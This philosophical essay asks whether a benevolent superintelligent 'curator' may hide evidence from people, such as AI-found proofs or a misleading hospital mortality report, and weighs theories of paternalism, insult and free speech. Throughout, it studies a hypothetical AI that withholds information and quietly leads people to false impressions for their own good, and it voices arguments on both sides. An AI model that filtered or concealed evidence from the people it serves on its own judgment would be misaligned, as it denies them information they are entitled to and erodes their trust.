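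But these mathematicians don't ask anyone to hide a finished proof. Wilton complains that OpenAI hasn't said how it chose the problems or how often its attempts failed. AGMAI, an independent group of nine mathematicians that OpenAI had asked for advice, surveyed their colleagues and received over 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group urges AI companies to release significant results "as soon as possible" and to pay for the work of understanding them, without directing that work. The respondents were self-selected, and they were asked how to release results responsibly, not whether secrecy might be good for them. Still, if many mathematicians had wanted OpenAI to withhold the answers, the survey was an obvious occasion to say so.

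Many of them did wish that OpenAI had left the problems alone. AGMAI asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that only the companies can use. The Association for Human Mathematics, which aims to protect mathematics as a human activity, wrote more bluntly of the October release that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" (AHM, 2026). Leaving a problem unsolved is quite different from solving it and hiding the solution. If the curator never works on a conjecture, the mathematician who proves it really is the first to know, and nobody has to mislead her. However, people who could use the theorem in engineering or medicine may have to wait longer for it.

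Releasing a proof also doesn't always reveal why the theorem is true. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with help from Anthropic's Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. No human has read all of it, according to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), which quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

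De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, and that the AI proofs haven't. The Lean code does prove the theorem, but they are right that people want more from a proof than certainty. Mill thought nobody needed to hear objections to geometry, because all the argument is on one side, but he assumed that students learn the demonstrations as well as the theorems. Someone who knows only that a computer has checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is in Helen's position, although nobody has hidden anything from them.

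Mathematicians therefore still have a lot to discover about a theorem after an AI system has proved it. McBurnett quotes Terence Tao, who wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proof of each. A released proof can also teach people something they weren't looking for. In Proofs and Prompts, Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he says, "could not be farther apart". He would have missed this if OpenAI had hidden the solutions to protect his sense of discovery.

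A superintelligence might explain its proofs so well that readers had little left to work out, which could revive the case for hiding them. Suppose the curator hides a clear and complete proof, and a mathematician finds her own after seven years. Her achievement is real, because she succeeded through her own skill and overcame a serious obstacle, which is all Pritchard's account requires. She also understands the theorem better than she would have from reading the hidden proof.

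However, the curator arranged for her to believe throughout that nobody knew the answer, and she chose to spend seven years on the problem partly for that reason. Had she known, she might have worked on something the curator couldn't do, or spent more time with her children. Her work also benefits everyone else less than she thinks, because they could have had the theorem seven years earlier. Although she ends up understanding the theorem very well, she misunderstands a large part of her own life. A curator that cares about understanding should count that against the plan.

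Withholding an answer is different when somebody has asked not to hear it. A mathematician who wants to work on a problem herself could ask the curator to keep any solution from her until she requests it. She knows that a solution may exist, so she isn't deceived, and everyone else can still read any solution there is. Some mathematicians already follow a stricter rule. Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) describes the association's "AI-free" option, under which members promise to find proofs and explore examples without any AI tools. Their reasons range from the state of mathematics to the state of the planet, so the rule isn't only about avoiding spoilers, but it shows that people will bind themselves in this way.

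Such a rule needs some care, because even the news that a problem has been solved can be a spoiler. One of OpenAI's results showed that an object called Thompson's group F lacks a property known as amenability, and anyone who hears this can stop trying to prove that F has it. So the mathematician may want the curator to hide which way the answer went, or to give her one hint a month. She may also need help resisting the temptation to look. A reader of Yudkowsky's post recalls spending weeks on the puzzles in computer adventure games, and says that players can now look up the solutions and can't help cheating. The mathematician could ask the curator to make her wait a day before it shows her anything, and still be free to change her mind.

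A mathematician's private rule against reading the answers can't make her the first to solve a problem, and it won't get her a job early in her career if her rivals read them. Bradford's worry about incentives concerns the whole profession, so addressing it probably requires a rule that the profession adopts openly. Computers have played chess far better than any human for years, and anyone may study their moves, but the rules bar players from consulting them during a tournament game. Mathematicians could similarly set up prizes or posts for work done without AI, while keeping the curator's proofs available in the library.

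## Whether filtering insults people's ability to reason

In 1996 the US Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island ban on advertising the price of alcohol. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that bans on truthful advertising that doesn't mislead usually rest on "the offensive assumption that the public will respond 'irrationally' to the truth". Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, quotes the remark as an example of a common complaint about paternalism, that it is insulting. Many people would make the same complaint about the curator. Set out in steps, it runs:

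1. The curator withholds evidence from people because it expects them to handle it badly.
2. To act on that expectation towards a competent adult is to treat her as unfit to reason.
3. It is insulting to treat a competent adult as unfit to reason.
4. So the curator's filtering insults her, whatever it does for her beliefs.

This argument applies the insult view, on which paternalism is wrong because it rests on or expresses a low opinion of a person's ability to judge. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin points out that an argument of this kind gives only one reason against interfering, which other reasons may outweigh. Most people would stop a stranger from stepping in front of a bus, even if that insulted him. Dworkin also notes that the argument applies to gentle steering as well as force, since someone who nudges people also assumes that they would otherwise choose badly. The curator therefore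 can't avoid the insult by ranking a report low instead of hiding it.

### Three accounts of the insult

Philosophers who accept the insult view disagree about where the insult comes from. Seana Shiffrin thinks it comes from taking over what is properly another person's to judge or do because one believes one's own judgment or ability is in some respect better. *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?* (Fox 2019) discusses Shiffrin's main example. Someone in the audience at a philosophy talk is asking an important question badly, and a colleague cuts in and asks it properly. She may care only about hearing the answer, but she still insults the questioner, because he had the floor and the question was his to ask.

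Suppose the curator hides the hospital's report of extra deaths, which would make readers doubt a safe treatment. Interpreting the report is the reader's business, much as wording the question was the questioner's, and the curator has taken over that task because it would do it better. Shiffrin's account doesn't require the curator to have a low opinion of the reader. The reader might be the best statistician in the country, and the curator would still consider its own judgment superior.

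Jonathan Quong defines a paternalistic act as one that aims to benefit someone and is motivated by a negative judgment about her ability to make the right decision for her own good. He thinks such an act demeans her because it treats her as lacking, at least temporarily, the ability to pursue her own good rationally. Often it also treats her as inferior to the paternalist, who sees no such failing in himself.

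Quong's definition requires the negative judgment to be about how well a person would decide if they had the relevant information. If the curator hides the report because readers don't know that the hospital treated mainly very ill patients, it has judged only that they are missing a fact. If it thinks they would still decide badly after learning that fact, it has made the kind of judgment Quong objects to.

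Cornell thinks the insult lies in what an act expresses, whatever its motive. In his view, a paternalistic act implies that the actor knows better than someone else about a matter that is normally that other person's to control, and it is wrong to the extent that this implication is offensive. In one of his examples, a park ranger who wants to protect rare lichens puts up a sign that forbids climbing on some rocks. She hasn't thought about the climbers at all. But climbers have had accidents there, so they can reasonably take the sign as a comment on their judgment, and Cornell counts it as paternalistic.

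Suppose the curator hides the hospital's report to protect the patients' privacy, and its readers learn only that it hid something about deaths. Shiffrin and Quong would find no insult, since the curator had no view about how well anyone would judge the report. Cornell probably would, because readers could reasonably conclude that the curator didn't trust them. The curator could remove the insult by mentioning the patients' privacy, just as the ranger could have mentioned the lichens.

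Fox doubts that paternalism involves any special insult. A burglar who steals a television also insults its owner by treating them as someone whose rights don't count. Paternalists differ, on Fox's view, because they act out of concern for the person they interfere with. Their concern softens the insult by acknowledging that the person matters, and it partly excuses them if they are mistaken.

This may not help the curator, even though it is benevolent by assumption, because Fox separates caring about a person from aiming at her good. He imagines an impartial utilitarian, who wants as much happiness in the world as possible and travels around improving people's lives without caring about any of them. A curator that hides a report to raise the average accuracy of a billion people's beliefs may be more like this traveller than like a worried friend.

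### Whether the curator expects people to reason badly

The argument's premise, that the curator expects people to handle evidence badly, isn't always true. Stevens was writing about truthful advertising that didn't mislead. The hospital's report is also truthful, but it misleads even careful readers. A curator that hides the report for this reason assumes that the public will respond rationally.

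A critic of filtering can reply that the curator could have published the report with an explanation that the patients were already very ill. If it withholds the report because it thinks readers would misunderstand or forget the explanation, it has a low opinion of how they would handle the evidence, and the objection that filtering insults their ability to reason still applies.

But some reasons for not explaining insult nobody, such as protecting patients' private records. Or the deaths may have been bad luck, leaving nothing to explain. The curator may then recognise that readers who can't check its record would be sensible to give its word little weight. There may be a lot wrong with hiding the report for that reason, but the curator wouldn't be underrating anyone's ability to reason.

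Cornell would ask whether an inoffensive justification is available, whatever the curator's actual reason. He gives the example of daylight saving time. A government that changes the clocks gets people out of bed earlier for their own benefit without having to suppose that they misjudge their own interests, because someone whose employer expects her from nine to five can't move her day forward on her own. The curator has a comparable defence when it can't explain a report without exposing patients. When it could explain the report in one sentence but hides it anyway, an inoffensive justification is much harder to find.

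### Whether expecting mistakes is an insult

Suppose the curator does expect readers to make mistakes, even when they have the explanation. In *Adding Insult to Injury*, Bishop (2024) argues that this expectation needn't insult anyone. Bishop is defending government censorship of speech that might persuade people to harm others, so his censor isn't mainly trying to improve its audience. But his argument about mistakes applies to the curator too.

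Bishop uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term "appraisal respect" for esteem that depends on how good someone is at something. A censor shows citizens a lack of appraisal respect because it doubts that they can manage their own beliefs. Whether this insults them depends on how hard that task is. A PhD supervisor may mark dozens of places where a student's thesis could be better, but the student has no reason to feel insulted if the supervisor understands that writing a thesis is difficult and that everyone makes mistakes.

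Bishop thinks that working out what to believe is difficult in the same way. The evidence about vaccines or climate change is technical, everyone is subject to biases, and persuasive speakers exploit both facts. Bishop writes that "there is nothing insulting about being told you are human." Circumstances can make judging evidence harder still. Some religious leaders persuade seriously ill followers to donate thousands of dollars to the church instead of spending the money on treatment, and recognising that desperate people are easy to exploit does not insult them. Even an intelligent patient might misjudge a report of unexpected deaths if she reads it the night before her own treatment.

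However, the supervisor hands the thesis back and trusts the student to understand her comments and make the changes himself. If she behaved like the curator, she would remove confusing results from his desk so that he reached the right conclusion. He could fairly object to that, even if she thought no less of him than of her other students.

Even a reader who exaggerates the strength of evidence won't be misled by the report once she takes the explanation into account. To prefer hiding the report, the curator must therefore expect her to ignore or forget an explanation printed next to it. Perhaps many people would, but that is a more serious failing than giving a number slightly too much weight, and the curator would need evidence of it. Bishop himself says that a government insults its citizens if it censors hate speech out of an exaggerated fear, when most of them would have dismissed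 it as nonsense.

In *Paternalism at a Distance*, Turner (2024) argues that we can expect someone to make a mistake without treating her as unfit to reason. People can have an ability and still make errors in using it, just as a tennis player who double-faults still knows how to serve. Since nobody is perfectly rational, recognising someone as a reasoner can only mean recognising her as an imperfect one.

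Turner mainly argues against Quong's claim that paternalism denies or lowers a person's moral status. Moral status is the consideration everyone is owed regardless of personal qualities, so a justified low estimate of someone's reasoning doesn't change it. Quong might reply that people should treat one another as if they all reasoned equally well. Turner answers that equality can hardly require everyone to pretend something obviously false.

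A low estimate of someone's ability to reason can damage their social status, which consists of what other people think of them. If the curator hid medical reports only from the people of one town, and this became known, people in neighbouring towns might look down on them. Hiding the reports from everyone wouldn't have this effect.

Turner also doubts that citizens should feel inferior when a state corrects their choices, because a state has no appetite or willpower to compare with theirs: "The state doesn't drink Coke or wear seatbelts." The curator is similar, since few people feel humiliated when a calculator multiplies faster than they do. But the officials who run a state are the citizens' peers and may look down on them. Turner therefore thinks a paternalistic government has to reassure citizens that officials who believe they can do better for them don't believe they are better than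 them. If only the curator's engineers could read the hidden reports, people would need the same reassurance about the engineers.

Turner's reply reflects a more general doubt about the insult view. Sarah Conly, who defends coercive paternalism, and Gerald Dworkin are among the philosophers who don't see how acting on a well-supported judgment about someone's abilities could be wrong just because the judgment is unflattering. David Enoch adds that nobody has a moral right to other people's good opinion. Fox gives the example that someone who denies that Serena Williams is a great tennis player is mistaken but doesn't wrong her. Fox concludes that the insult in paternalism must be a lack of recognition respect, the regard owed to someone simply as a person.

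One can still object to the curator's acting on its belief about its readers, even though these points make the belief itself hard to object to. Enoch allows that there is sometimes a reason not to act on an accurate belief about another person's shortcomings. Suppose a teacher knows from years of records that a student will almost certainly fail an exam. It would be wrong for the teacher to lock her out of the exam hall, even though there is nothing wrong with the teacher's belief. The student could complain that she had lost something she was entitled to, while agreeing that she would have failed.

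Dworkin suggests that someone might accept that a restriction would make her better off and still claim the right to decide for herself. Likewise, a reader could admit that she is very bad at interpreting hospital statistics and still want to see the report. She and the curator would then agree about her abilities, so she couldn't object that the filter underrates them.

### Why beliefs are more sensitive than seat belts

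When governments require seat belts or regulate the small print in contracts, they expect people to make mistakes, yet few people feel insulted. A defender of the insult argument has to explain why filtering is different. Bishop suggests, on the critics' behalf, that people take more pride in managing some parts of their lives than others. Most would be more insulted by the suggestion that they can't look after their own children than by the suggestion that they can't drive safely without the government's help. People may also be sensitive about their ability to decide what is true. The philosopher Peter de Marneffe, whom Cornell quotes, similarly holds that the freedom to marry symbolises adulthood, unlike the freedom to drive without a seat belt.

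Pride alone is a poor guide, because people are often proud of abilities they don't have. Bishop suspects critics of censorship of some vanity. But judging evidence is still special, because people use this ability to argue with those who interfere with them. A driver who thinks the seat-belt law is silly can obey it and still look up the accident figures and write to a newspaper. A reader whom the curator doesn't trust with the evidence about a vaccine can't show that she would have judged it well. Any complaint she makes about the filter also relies on the judgment that the curator already distrusts.

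How much the insult matters depends on the subject. Most people could accept being told they are bad at interpreting hospital statistics, but they would probably mind much more if the curator thought them unable to weigh arguments about God or whether to have children. Cornell thinks that even a mild nudge about marriage or pregnancy may be insulting. A curator that hid only misleading medical reports would therefore insult people less than one that filtered everything.

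### One filter for everyone, or one for each reader

A seat-belt law applies to everybody, but the curator could treat each reader differently. If it predicts that 5 readers out of 100 would misunderstand the hospital's report even with the explanation, it could hide the report from all 100 or only from those 5.

Quong's view favours the narrower filter. He compares a friend who offers someone money to visit a natural park with a state that subsidises the park for everyone. The friend knows the person and may have good reason to think he needs the encouragement, while the state treats all its citizens as if they couldn't appreciate nature without being paid. On this reasoning, hiding the report from all 100 readers disrespects the 95 who would have understood it.

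Turner thinks the general policy is more respectful. He imagines a busybody who posts free park tickets through letter boxes at random because she thinks people in general don't appreciate nature. A recipient might find this odd, but would hardly take it personally. It would be much worse if she enclosed a letter saying that she knew him and had noticed that he didn't appreciate nature. A general policy implies that some people need help without identifying them.

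Cornell also thinks that singling people out makes paternalism more insulting. In George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*, Edward Casaubon leaves his estate to his wife, Dorothea, on condition that she doesn't marry Will Ladislaw. The condition wounds Dorothea and Ladislaw because it singles him out by name. Cornell is especially concerned about groups that already feel the government doesn't respect them. Sending advice about schools only to poor parents may suggest that they choose badly for their children, whereas spending more on their children's schools suggests only that they need the money. If the curator's 5 readers in every 100 were mostly people who had left school early, hiding the report from them would suggest that they, too, choose badly.

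Quong has a harsher comparison for general policies. If the police know that one unidentified member of a racial group has committed a crime, they can't justify imprisoning the whole group by pointing out that one prisoner is guilty. Turner replies that imprisonment violates the rights of the innocent and stigmatises them, while a park subsidy does neither. Hiding a report falls between the two. It doesn't stigmatise the 95 readers who would have understood the report, but it does deprive them of it, whereas people who already love parks lose very little from a subsidy.

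The curator therefore can't hide the report without giving offense. If it hides the report from everyone, 95 people lose evidence they would have used properly, even though the curator thinks well of them. If it hides the report only from the other 5, it has judged each of them individually as unable to use it properly, and they may find out as soon as they talk to a friend who saw it.

### One report and a standing policy

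Cornell describes two husbands whose wives work too much. The first cancels his wife's Friday meetings without asking her and marches her out of the office for a weekend of sailing, which she loves. The second never forces his wife to do anything, but he hides her phone where she is likely to forget it, doesn't pass on messages from work, and gets their daughter to ring the office and say she misses her mother.

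Cornell finds the second husband more objectionable, although his wife could resist each of his tricks more easily than the first wife could resist being dragged to a boat. The first husband implies that he knows better on one occasion, while the second implies that his wife can't run her own life. Cornell thinks that people should be humble enough to accept an occasional hint that they are mistaken, but that paternalism becomes insulting when it implies "wholesale superiority".

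An otherwise open system that withheld a single report would resemble the first husband. The curator is more like the second, even if it hides only one report in 10,000, because it examines every report and releases the other 9,999 only after deciding that people can cope with them. A parent who opens all of a teenager's letters treats her as someone who needs supervision, even if the parent hands over nearly every one.

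According to Cornell, democracy makes a government's paternalism easier to accept. The voters and legislators who adopt a seat-belt law have to wear seat belts themselves, and someone who objects to one paternalistic law may have voted for another. Democracy offers less reassurance when the political process is distant and hard to see into. The curator's readers have even less reassurance, because the curator reads everything it hides from them and they can't filter what it reads for its own good.

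Turner (2023), in *On the expressive theory of paternalism*, agrees that constant interference is usually worse than a single intervention, but attributes this to lost autonomy rather than to insult. The loss depends on how forceful the interference is, how many choices it affects, and how valuable those choices are. The first wife loses one Friday at work, while the second loses control over her whole working life. Similarly, a filter on every subject could greatly reduce people's control over their own inquiry, even if each omission was small.

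Turner also thinks people should distrust a government that claims to know better about practically everything, because the claim is implausible. This reason doesn't apply to the curator, because a superintelligence really would know better than its readers about nearly everything. It might offer that fact as a defence.

### Whether an accurate low opinion can insult

Cornell replies to this defence that truth protects people against a charge of libel but not against a charge of insult. A stranger who stops a man in the street to tell him he is overweight insults him even if the remark is true. Nobody would tell the Queen of England about a stain on her clothes, however obvious it was. Showing respect sometimes means overlooking people's failings, or at least not announcing them.

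Cornell is right that a true remark can be insulting, but not every true remark about a failing is. A doctor can tell the same man that he is overweight without insulting him, because he came for advice, she has a good reason to mention his weight, and he remains free to ignore her. The curator may have a good reason for its filter, but its readers haven't asked for it and can't ignore it. Whether the filter insults them therefore depends on more than whether the curator is right about their failings.

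A superintelligence could say that it knows more than people do about nearly everything without insulting them, although this would be a strange thing for a neighbour to say. The insult would lie in adding that people are therefore better off not seeing a particular report. That doesn't follow, since the superintelligence could often use its greater knowledge to explain the report instead.

Turner has a more basic objection to Cornell's theory. If the wrong in paternalism lies in what it expresses, a government could remove the wrong by changing how people understand its policies. Turner imagines a government that sincerely believes in looking after its citizens' welfare, and persuades them over several decades of open discussion that doing so shows them respect. The policies, the motives and the effects on people's freedom stay the same, but nobody can reasonably feel insulted any more,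 so on Cornell's theory the wrong has gone. Turner finds this hard to believe, and also objects that, on this theory, interference isn't paternalistic if its true motive stays secret.

This objection is particularly serious when the paternalist is the curator, which would control most of what people heard about filtering. Cornell mentions work by Sunita Sah and colleagues which suggests that people find nudges less objectionable when they have been made aware of their own weaknesses. The curator could, without lying, remind its readers every day of mistakes they had made, until most of them welcomed the filter. On Cornell's theory, that might make its filtering harmless.

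Turner thinks people who feel insulted by paternalism are usually reacting to an attitude they believe it reveals. They ask, "Is that how you think of me?!", and if the answer is no, he sees little left to worry about in the insult itself. The curator may be able to answer no honestly. It might admire a reader's intelligence, expect her to weigh the hospital's report correctly, and hide the report only because she can't check the curator's claim that the treatment is safe. If hiding the report still wrongs her, the wrong must be something other than a low opinion of her reasoning.

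## Whether filtering denies people's standing as thinkers

Most democracies give every adult a vote without asking whether she will use it well. Several philosophers think people have a similar claim to hear evidence and arguments and judge them for themselves. If they are right, the curator could wrong a reader by hiding the hospital's report even if it admired her reasoning, because she was entitled to judge the report whether or not she would judge it well. The curator would have appraisal respect for her abilities but would deny her the recognition respect owed to any person.

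### Free speech from the listener's side

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's 1972 paper, "A Theory of Freedom of Expression", considered censorship from the audience's side, though people usually think of it as a wrong to speakers. He argued that a state can have only the powers that citizens could grant it while still seeing themselves as autonomous, which meant deciding for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on. Such citizens couldn't let the state ban speech on the ground that it might give them false beliefs. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) says that his earlier theory held audiences responsible for their own beliefs.

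In a 1992 essay in The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished instrumental from constitutive arguments for free speech. Instrumental arguments are based on its good effects, such as honest government or the discovery of truth. Dworkin described them as "a collective bet that free speech will do us more good than harm". Constitutive arguments are based on the principle that a just society has to treat competent adults as responsible moral agents. A government denies people's responsibility, he wrote, "when it decrees that they cannot be trusted to hear opinions" that might lead them to dangerous or offensive convictions.

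People make the instrumental bet largely because they don't trust officials to identify the truth. The bet would look much worse if a benevolent curator were usually right, but the constitutive argument doesn't depend on how likely the curator is to be right.

Thomas Nagel gave another argument of this kind in a 1995 essay, "Personal Rights and Public Space", which Bishop discusses. Most people think it wrong to kill one person to save five. Nagel explains this by saying that persons are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for the greater good. He thinks people's minds have a similar status, with each person's reason sovereign over her own beliefs and values, so nobody may shield her from views because they might influence her badly. Bishop illustrates the idea with an apple. Locking up Joan's apple stops John from stealing it, but controlling what he hears so that he never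 considers stealing it interferes with something more private to him.

Nagel also adopts the philosopher Frances Kamm's idea that it is bad for someone if it is permissible to harm her, whether or not anyone does. On this view, giving the curator permission to hide evidence lowers a reader's status even if it hides nothing from her.

John Gardner doubts this argument in *Nagel on Concealment and Exposure*, a review of Nagel's essays. Someone who would treat one person unjustly to save two others from the same treatment needn't call the act permissible, and may instead see it as an injustice they have good enough reason to commit. A curator could take the same view of hiding the report. That would avoid Kamm's point about permission, but only by conceding that the filter wrongs people.

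Dworkin's argument concerns people's convictions about politics, justice, faith and how to live, so it applies much more clearly to a curator that hides arguments about the existence of God than to one that hides a hospital's mortality figures. Dworkin also ties the argument to political power, since he thinks a government that demands obedience must let people make up their own minds. The curator gives no orders, but by controlling nearly everything people read, it could affect what they do at least as much as a government can by punishing them.

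### When the filter is for the listener's own accuracy

Dworkin and Nagel mainly discuss censorship that protects other people, such as bans on racist speech. Scanlon's 1972 theory also covers harm to listeners themselves, including the harm of coming to believe something false, so it applies directly to the curator.

The best reason for overriding a listener's claim no longer applies when the aim is to improve her accuracy. A state banning a speech that might start a riot has to consider people who never agreed to run that risk. But when the curator hides the hospital's report to make a reader's beliefs more accurate, only her own interests are at stake, and adults normally decide for themselves how to trade those off. Nagel would let a state restrict expression only to prevent serious harms distinct from the expression itself, and it is hard to see how a reader's becoming less confident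 that a treatment is safe could be one of them.

But the change also gives the curator a better defence, because it can claim to serve the interest that free speech protects. Bernal and Axtell report that Ahlstrom-Vij replies to Scanlon in this way, arguing that epistemic paternalism is meant to help people form their beliefs in an informed way. Ahlstrom-Vij also thinks Scanlon's notion of autonomy doesn't pick out the cases that are actually objectionable.

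Scanlon now calls his 1972 theory's appeal to autonomy a mistake because it is "implausibly broad". It would seem to condemn even laws against false advertising, since they too restrict speech for giving people false beliefs. He also complains that "autonomy" has too many meanings, such as being in a good position to decide what to think and being responsible for what one thinks. In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech* he still ranks theories based on autonomy above their main rival, theories based on democracy, but says the concept of autonomy isn't helpful.

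He keeps his old principle for public discourse, meaning discussion of how we should govern ourselves, but gives a different reason for it. People have an important interest in making up their own minds, and a government with the power to suppress whatever it thinks misleading would clearly threaten that interest. He thinks the interest extends beyond politics. If a state banned the film *Brokeback Mountain* for showing homosexuality in a favourable light, it would threaten people's interest in deciding for themselves how to live as well as how to vote on gay marriage.

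Even a trustworthy censor threatens this interest, because it is an interest in making up one's own mind rather than in having correct beliefs. The curator removes a true report because of the judgment the reader would make, whereas a law against false advertising removes a lie and leaves the buyer to judge the product. Still, Scanlon now treats people's responsibility for their beliefs as a conclusion about which rules best protect their interests. Evidence that a filter protected those interests better could overturn that conclusion, but it couldn't overturn Nagel's claim.

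Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, revives the 1972 argument while acknowledging that Scanlon has mostly disowned it. Godfrey-Smith understands interference as an attempt to coerce or constrain someone, so arguing with people civilly doesn't count. Communication involves hearing as well as speaking, and Godfrey-Smith notes that enough interference with hearing can make speaking pointless. The doctors who wrote the report to warn their colleagues therefore have a complaint too, although the curator might say that it constrains nobody because the hospital's doctors can write whatever they like. Dworkin would probably support them, because he thinks moral responsibility includes telling others what one believes they need to know.

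### How much status people lose

Bishop accepts that censorship may affect people's status but doubts that they lose much of it. A state with narrow, carefully worded rules can still recognise a strong claim to hear arguments and override it only in certain cases. Losing an absolute claim to hear dangerous arguments seems much less terrible than losing an absolute claim against torture. Even strong defenders of free speech accept bans on inciting immediate violence.

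This argument is persuasive for a few narrow exceptions. The curator's exception is much wider, because the curator may withhold anything, on any subject, that would make a reader less accurate. If a man may choose his own meals except when his doctor knows of something healthier, and the doctor nearly always does, the man has almost no say over what he eats. The curator nearly always knows more than its readers, so their claim to judge for themselves would hold mainly where the curator had no reason to interfere.

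Bishop also argues that censorship raises people's status in one respect while lowering it in another. He borrows the point from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who was writing about killing one person to save five. If the killing is permissible, people become less inviolable but more "saveable", since each has a stronger claim to rescue. If six people didn't know which of them would be killed, each would be five times as likely to be saved as killed. Similarly, a ban on hate speech limits what everyone may hear, but it also treats the targets of that speech as worth protecting. Bishop accepts that the gain may make up for only part of the loss.

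Restricting hate speech protects its targets from other people, whereas the curator's filter protects the reader only from a conclusion she would have drawn herself. Small children get a great deal of that sort of protection, and nobody thinks it gives them a higher standing than adults. The protection would look more like a benefit to her status if she could waive it, as a creditor can forgive a debt, but she can't. Some protections are rightly impossible to waive. The law won't let anyone sell herself into slavery, but its purpose is to preserve her power to make decisions later, and the filter reduces that power.

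### Whether the claim has any support

Bishop's most serious complaint is that Nagel never shows that people's minds are inviolable. Nagel says censorship is wrong because it fails to recognise people's status as independent thinkers. If asked why that status rules out censorship, he can only repeat that people's minds are inviolable, which won't persuade anyone who doesn't already agree. Bishop also suspects that the view is selfish, since people should sometimes accept burdens for one another's sake.

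The charge of selfishness doesn't apply to someone who objects to a filter meant for her own benefit. The lack of an argument is more of a problem, but one can support a more modest claim than Nagel's by considering how people's decisions give others permission or authority to act. When a patient agrees to an operation, she gives the surgeon permission to cut her open. Her agreement has this effect because the decision was hers. If the surgeon had hidden a report because it would have made her refuse, most people would doubt that she had really given permission, even if the operation was safe. Similarly, an election gives the winner a right to govern partly because the voters made up their own minds, and that right would be much weaker if the winner had chosen what they could read.

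A society that lets people decide what others may do to them already treats them as entitled to judge for themselves. The curator would leave consent forms and elections in place but control most of what people considered before signing or voting.

This argument is compatible with withholding some information. It gives a person a strong claim to evidence that bears on her own decisions, such as a hospital's report on a treatment she may receive. It gives her a much weaker claim to a list of genetic changes that would make a bird virus spread between people, because hardly anyone has a decision to make that depends on the list.

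### Recognising that people think

Bishop's last reply is that a censor has to recognise people as thinkers, because nobody would bother to hide an argument from people who couldn't follow it. A government censors because its citizens can draw their own conclusions, and may draw harmful ones.

Bishop sees that this isn't enough. A sadistic murderer who enjoys extinguishing his victims' humanity also recognises that they are human. Critics want the censor to give people's capacity to think some weight when it decides how to treat them. Bishop answers that a government can do this and still judge that other considerations sometimes matter more. It may even censor for the sake of people's thinking, since targets of hate speech often withdraw from public debate and a ban might bring them back.

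One can test whether the curator gives any weight to people's capacity to judge for themselves. Suppose that hiding a report would make readers slightly more accurate. If the curator sometimes leaves such a report alone because the judgment belongs to readers, it gives that capacity some weight. If it always hides the report, it considers their reasoning only to predict what they will believe. A curator that simply maximised accuracy would fail this test, but one that withheld a report only to prevent a grave error might pass. Bishop is therefore right that filtering and recognition are compatible. But the government in his argument can justify censorship by citing people's safety and the burdens they owe one another, while a curator that filters only to make people better knowers can cite only their accuracy.

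### Why jurors don't seem demeaned

Judges routinely keep evidence from jurors, and hardly anyone thinks this lowers jurors' standing as thinkers. If the objection to the curator applied equally to courts, that would be a reason to doubt the objection. However, jury service has several features that the curator's filtering lacks.

During a trial, the judge controls what a juror hears about the defendant, but the juror can still read whatever she likes about vaccines, religion or the next election. The curator filters all of these subjects. Narrowing its scope would reduce how much of people's thinking it controls, but a curator that hid only evidence about vaccines could still deny readers' standing as thinkers on that subject.

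Courts also exclude evidence under public rules. Anyone can read Rule 403, lawyers can appeal a judge's ruling, and Congress can change the rule. Jurors often hear a lawyer object and the judge agree, so they know some evidence is being kept from them. The curator could publish its rules too, which would be an improvement. But public rules can still deny people's standing as thinkers, as a law that openly barred women from reading medical books would.

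Jury service is also temporary. Its restrictions come with the office of juror and end when the juror leaves it, so they imply little about her standing as a citizen. The curator's restrictions apply to people as members of the public, a role they can't leave.

Finally, a juror can usually find out after the trial what evidence the judge excluded, from news reports or the court's records. It is too late to change the verdict, but she can judge for herself whether the evidence should have been excluded. If she thinks the judge was wrong, she can tell other people and campaign to change the rule.

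This later access is probably the main reason jurors don't seem demeaned. Suppose a court barred jurors for life from learning what it had excluded. The trial would still concern one question, follow public rules and last two weeks, but the jurors would have a serious complaint. Now suppose the curator covered every subject for life but released whatever it had hidden after a month. Readers could then check each omission, and the filter would be more like a delay. The curator's permanent withholding therefore supports the objection more than its scope does, although the two together are worse than either alone.

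Even a month is too long for a patient who has to decide about the treatment tomorrow. Jurors also decide before they can see the excluded evidence, but they are deciding somebody else's case, using power that the public lends them and can put conditions on. The patient is deciding what happens to her own body. She needs access before she decides, so imitating a court wouldn't answer her complaint.

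### Fewer chances to practise

Dworkin's and Nagel's objections would apply even if filtering did not impair people's thinking. Riley (2017), in *The Beneficent Nudge Program and Epistemic Injustice*, worries that a large programme of well-meant nudges might leave some people less able to reason critically, or with fewer chances to do so. Riley calls this "reflective incapacitational injustice", a form of epistemic injustice, which is the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging someone as a knower. Riley accepts that some nudges are permissible or even called for, and that a nudge can respect autonomy, but argues that showing each nudge is acceptable doesn't justify the whole programme, because the harm can come from their combined effect.

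Riley is especially concerned with people's chances to think and argue about ends, meaning what is worth pursuing. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level, for example, has already decided that health is the goal. Riley objects to Cass Sunstein's principle that, roughly, a nudge is usually the best response when people predictably choose badly and nobody else gets hurt. In a world like ours, this principle would permit an indefinite number of nudges. Riley would therefore oppose any such programme until somebody shows that it meets the demands of epistemic justice.

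Although the curator hides only one report in 10,000, people still lose important practice, because the hidden reports are the misleading ones that teach them to ask how a hospital chose its patients. An airline that cancelled every flight in bad weather would have an excellent safety record, but its pilots would never learn to land in a storm. Bernal and Axtell mention a similar criticism of epistemic paternalism in general, that it creates some of the incompetence it is supposed to correct. If so, the filter would strengthen the case for keeping it, because people with less practice would make more mistakes without it.

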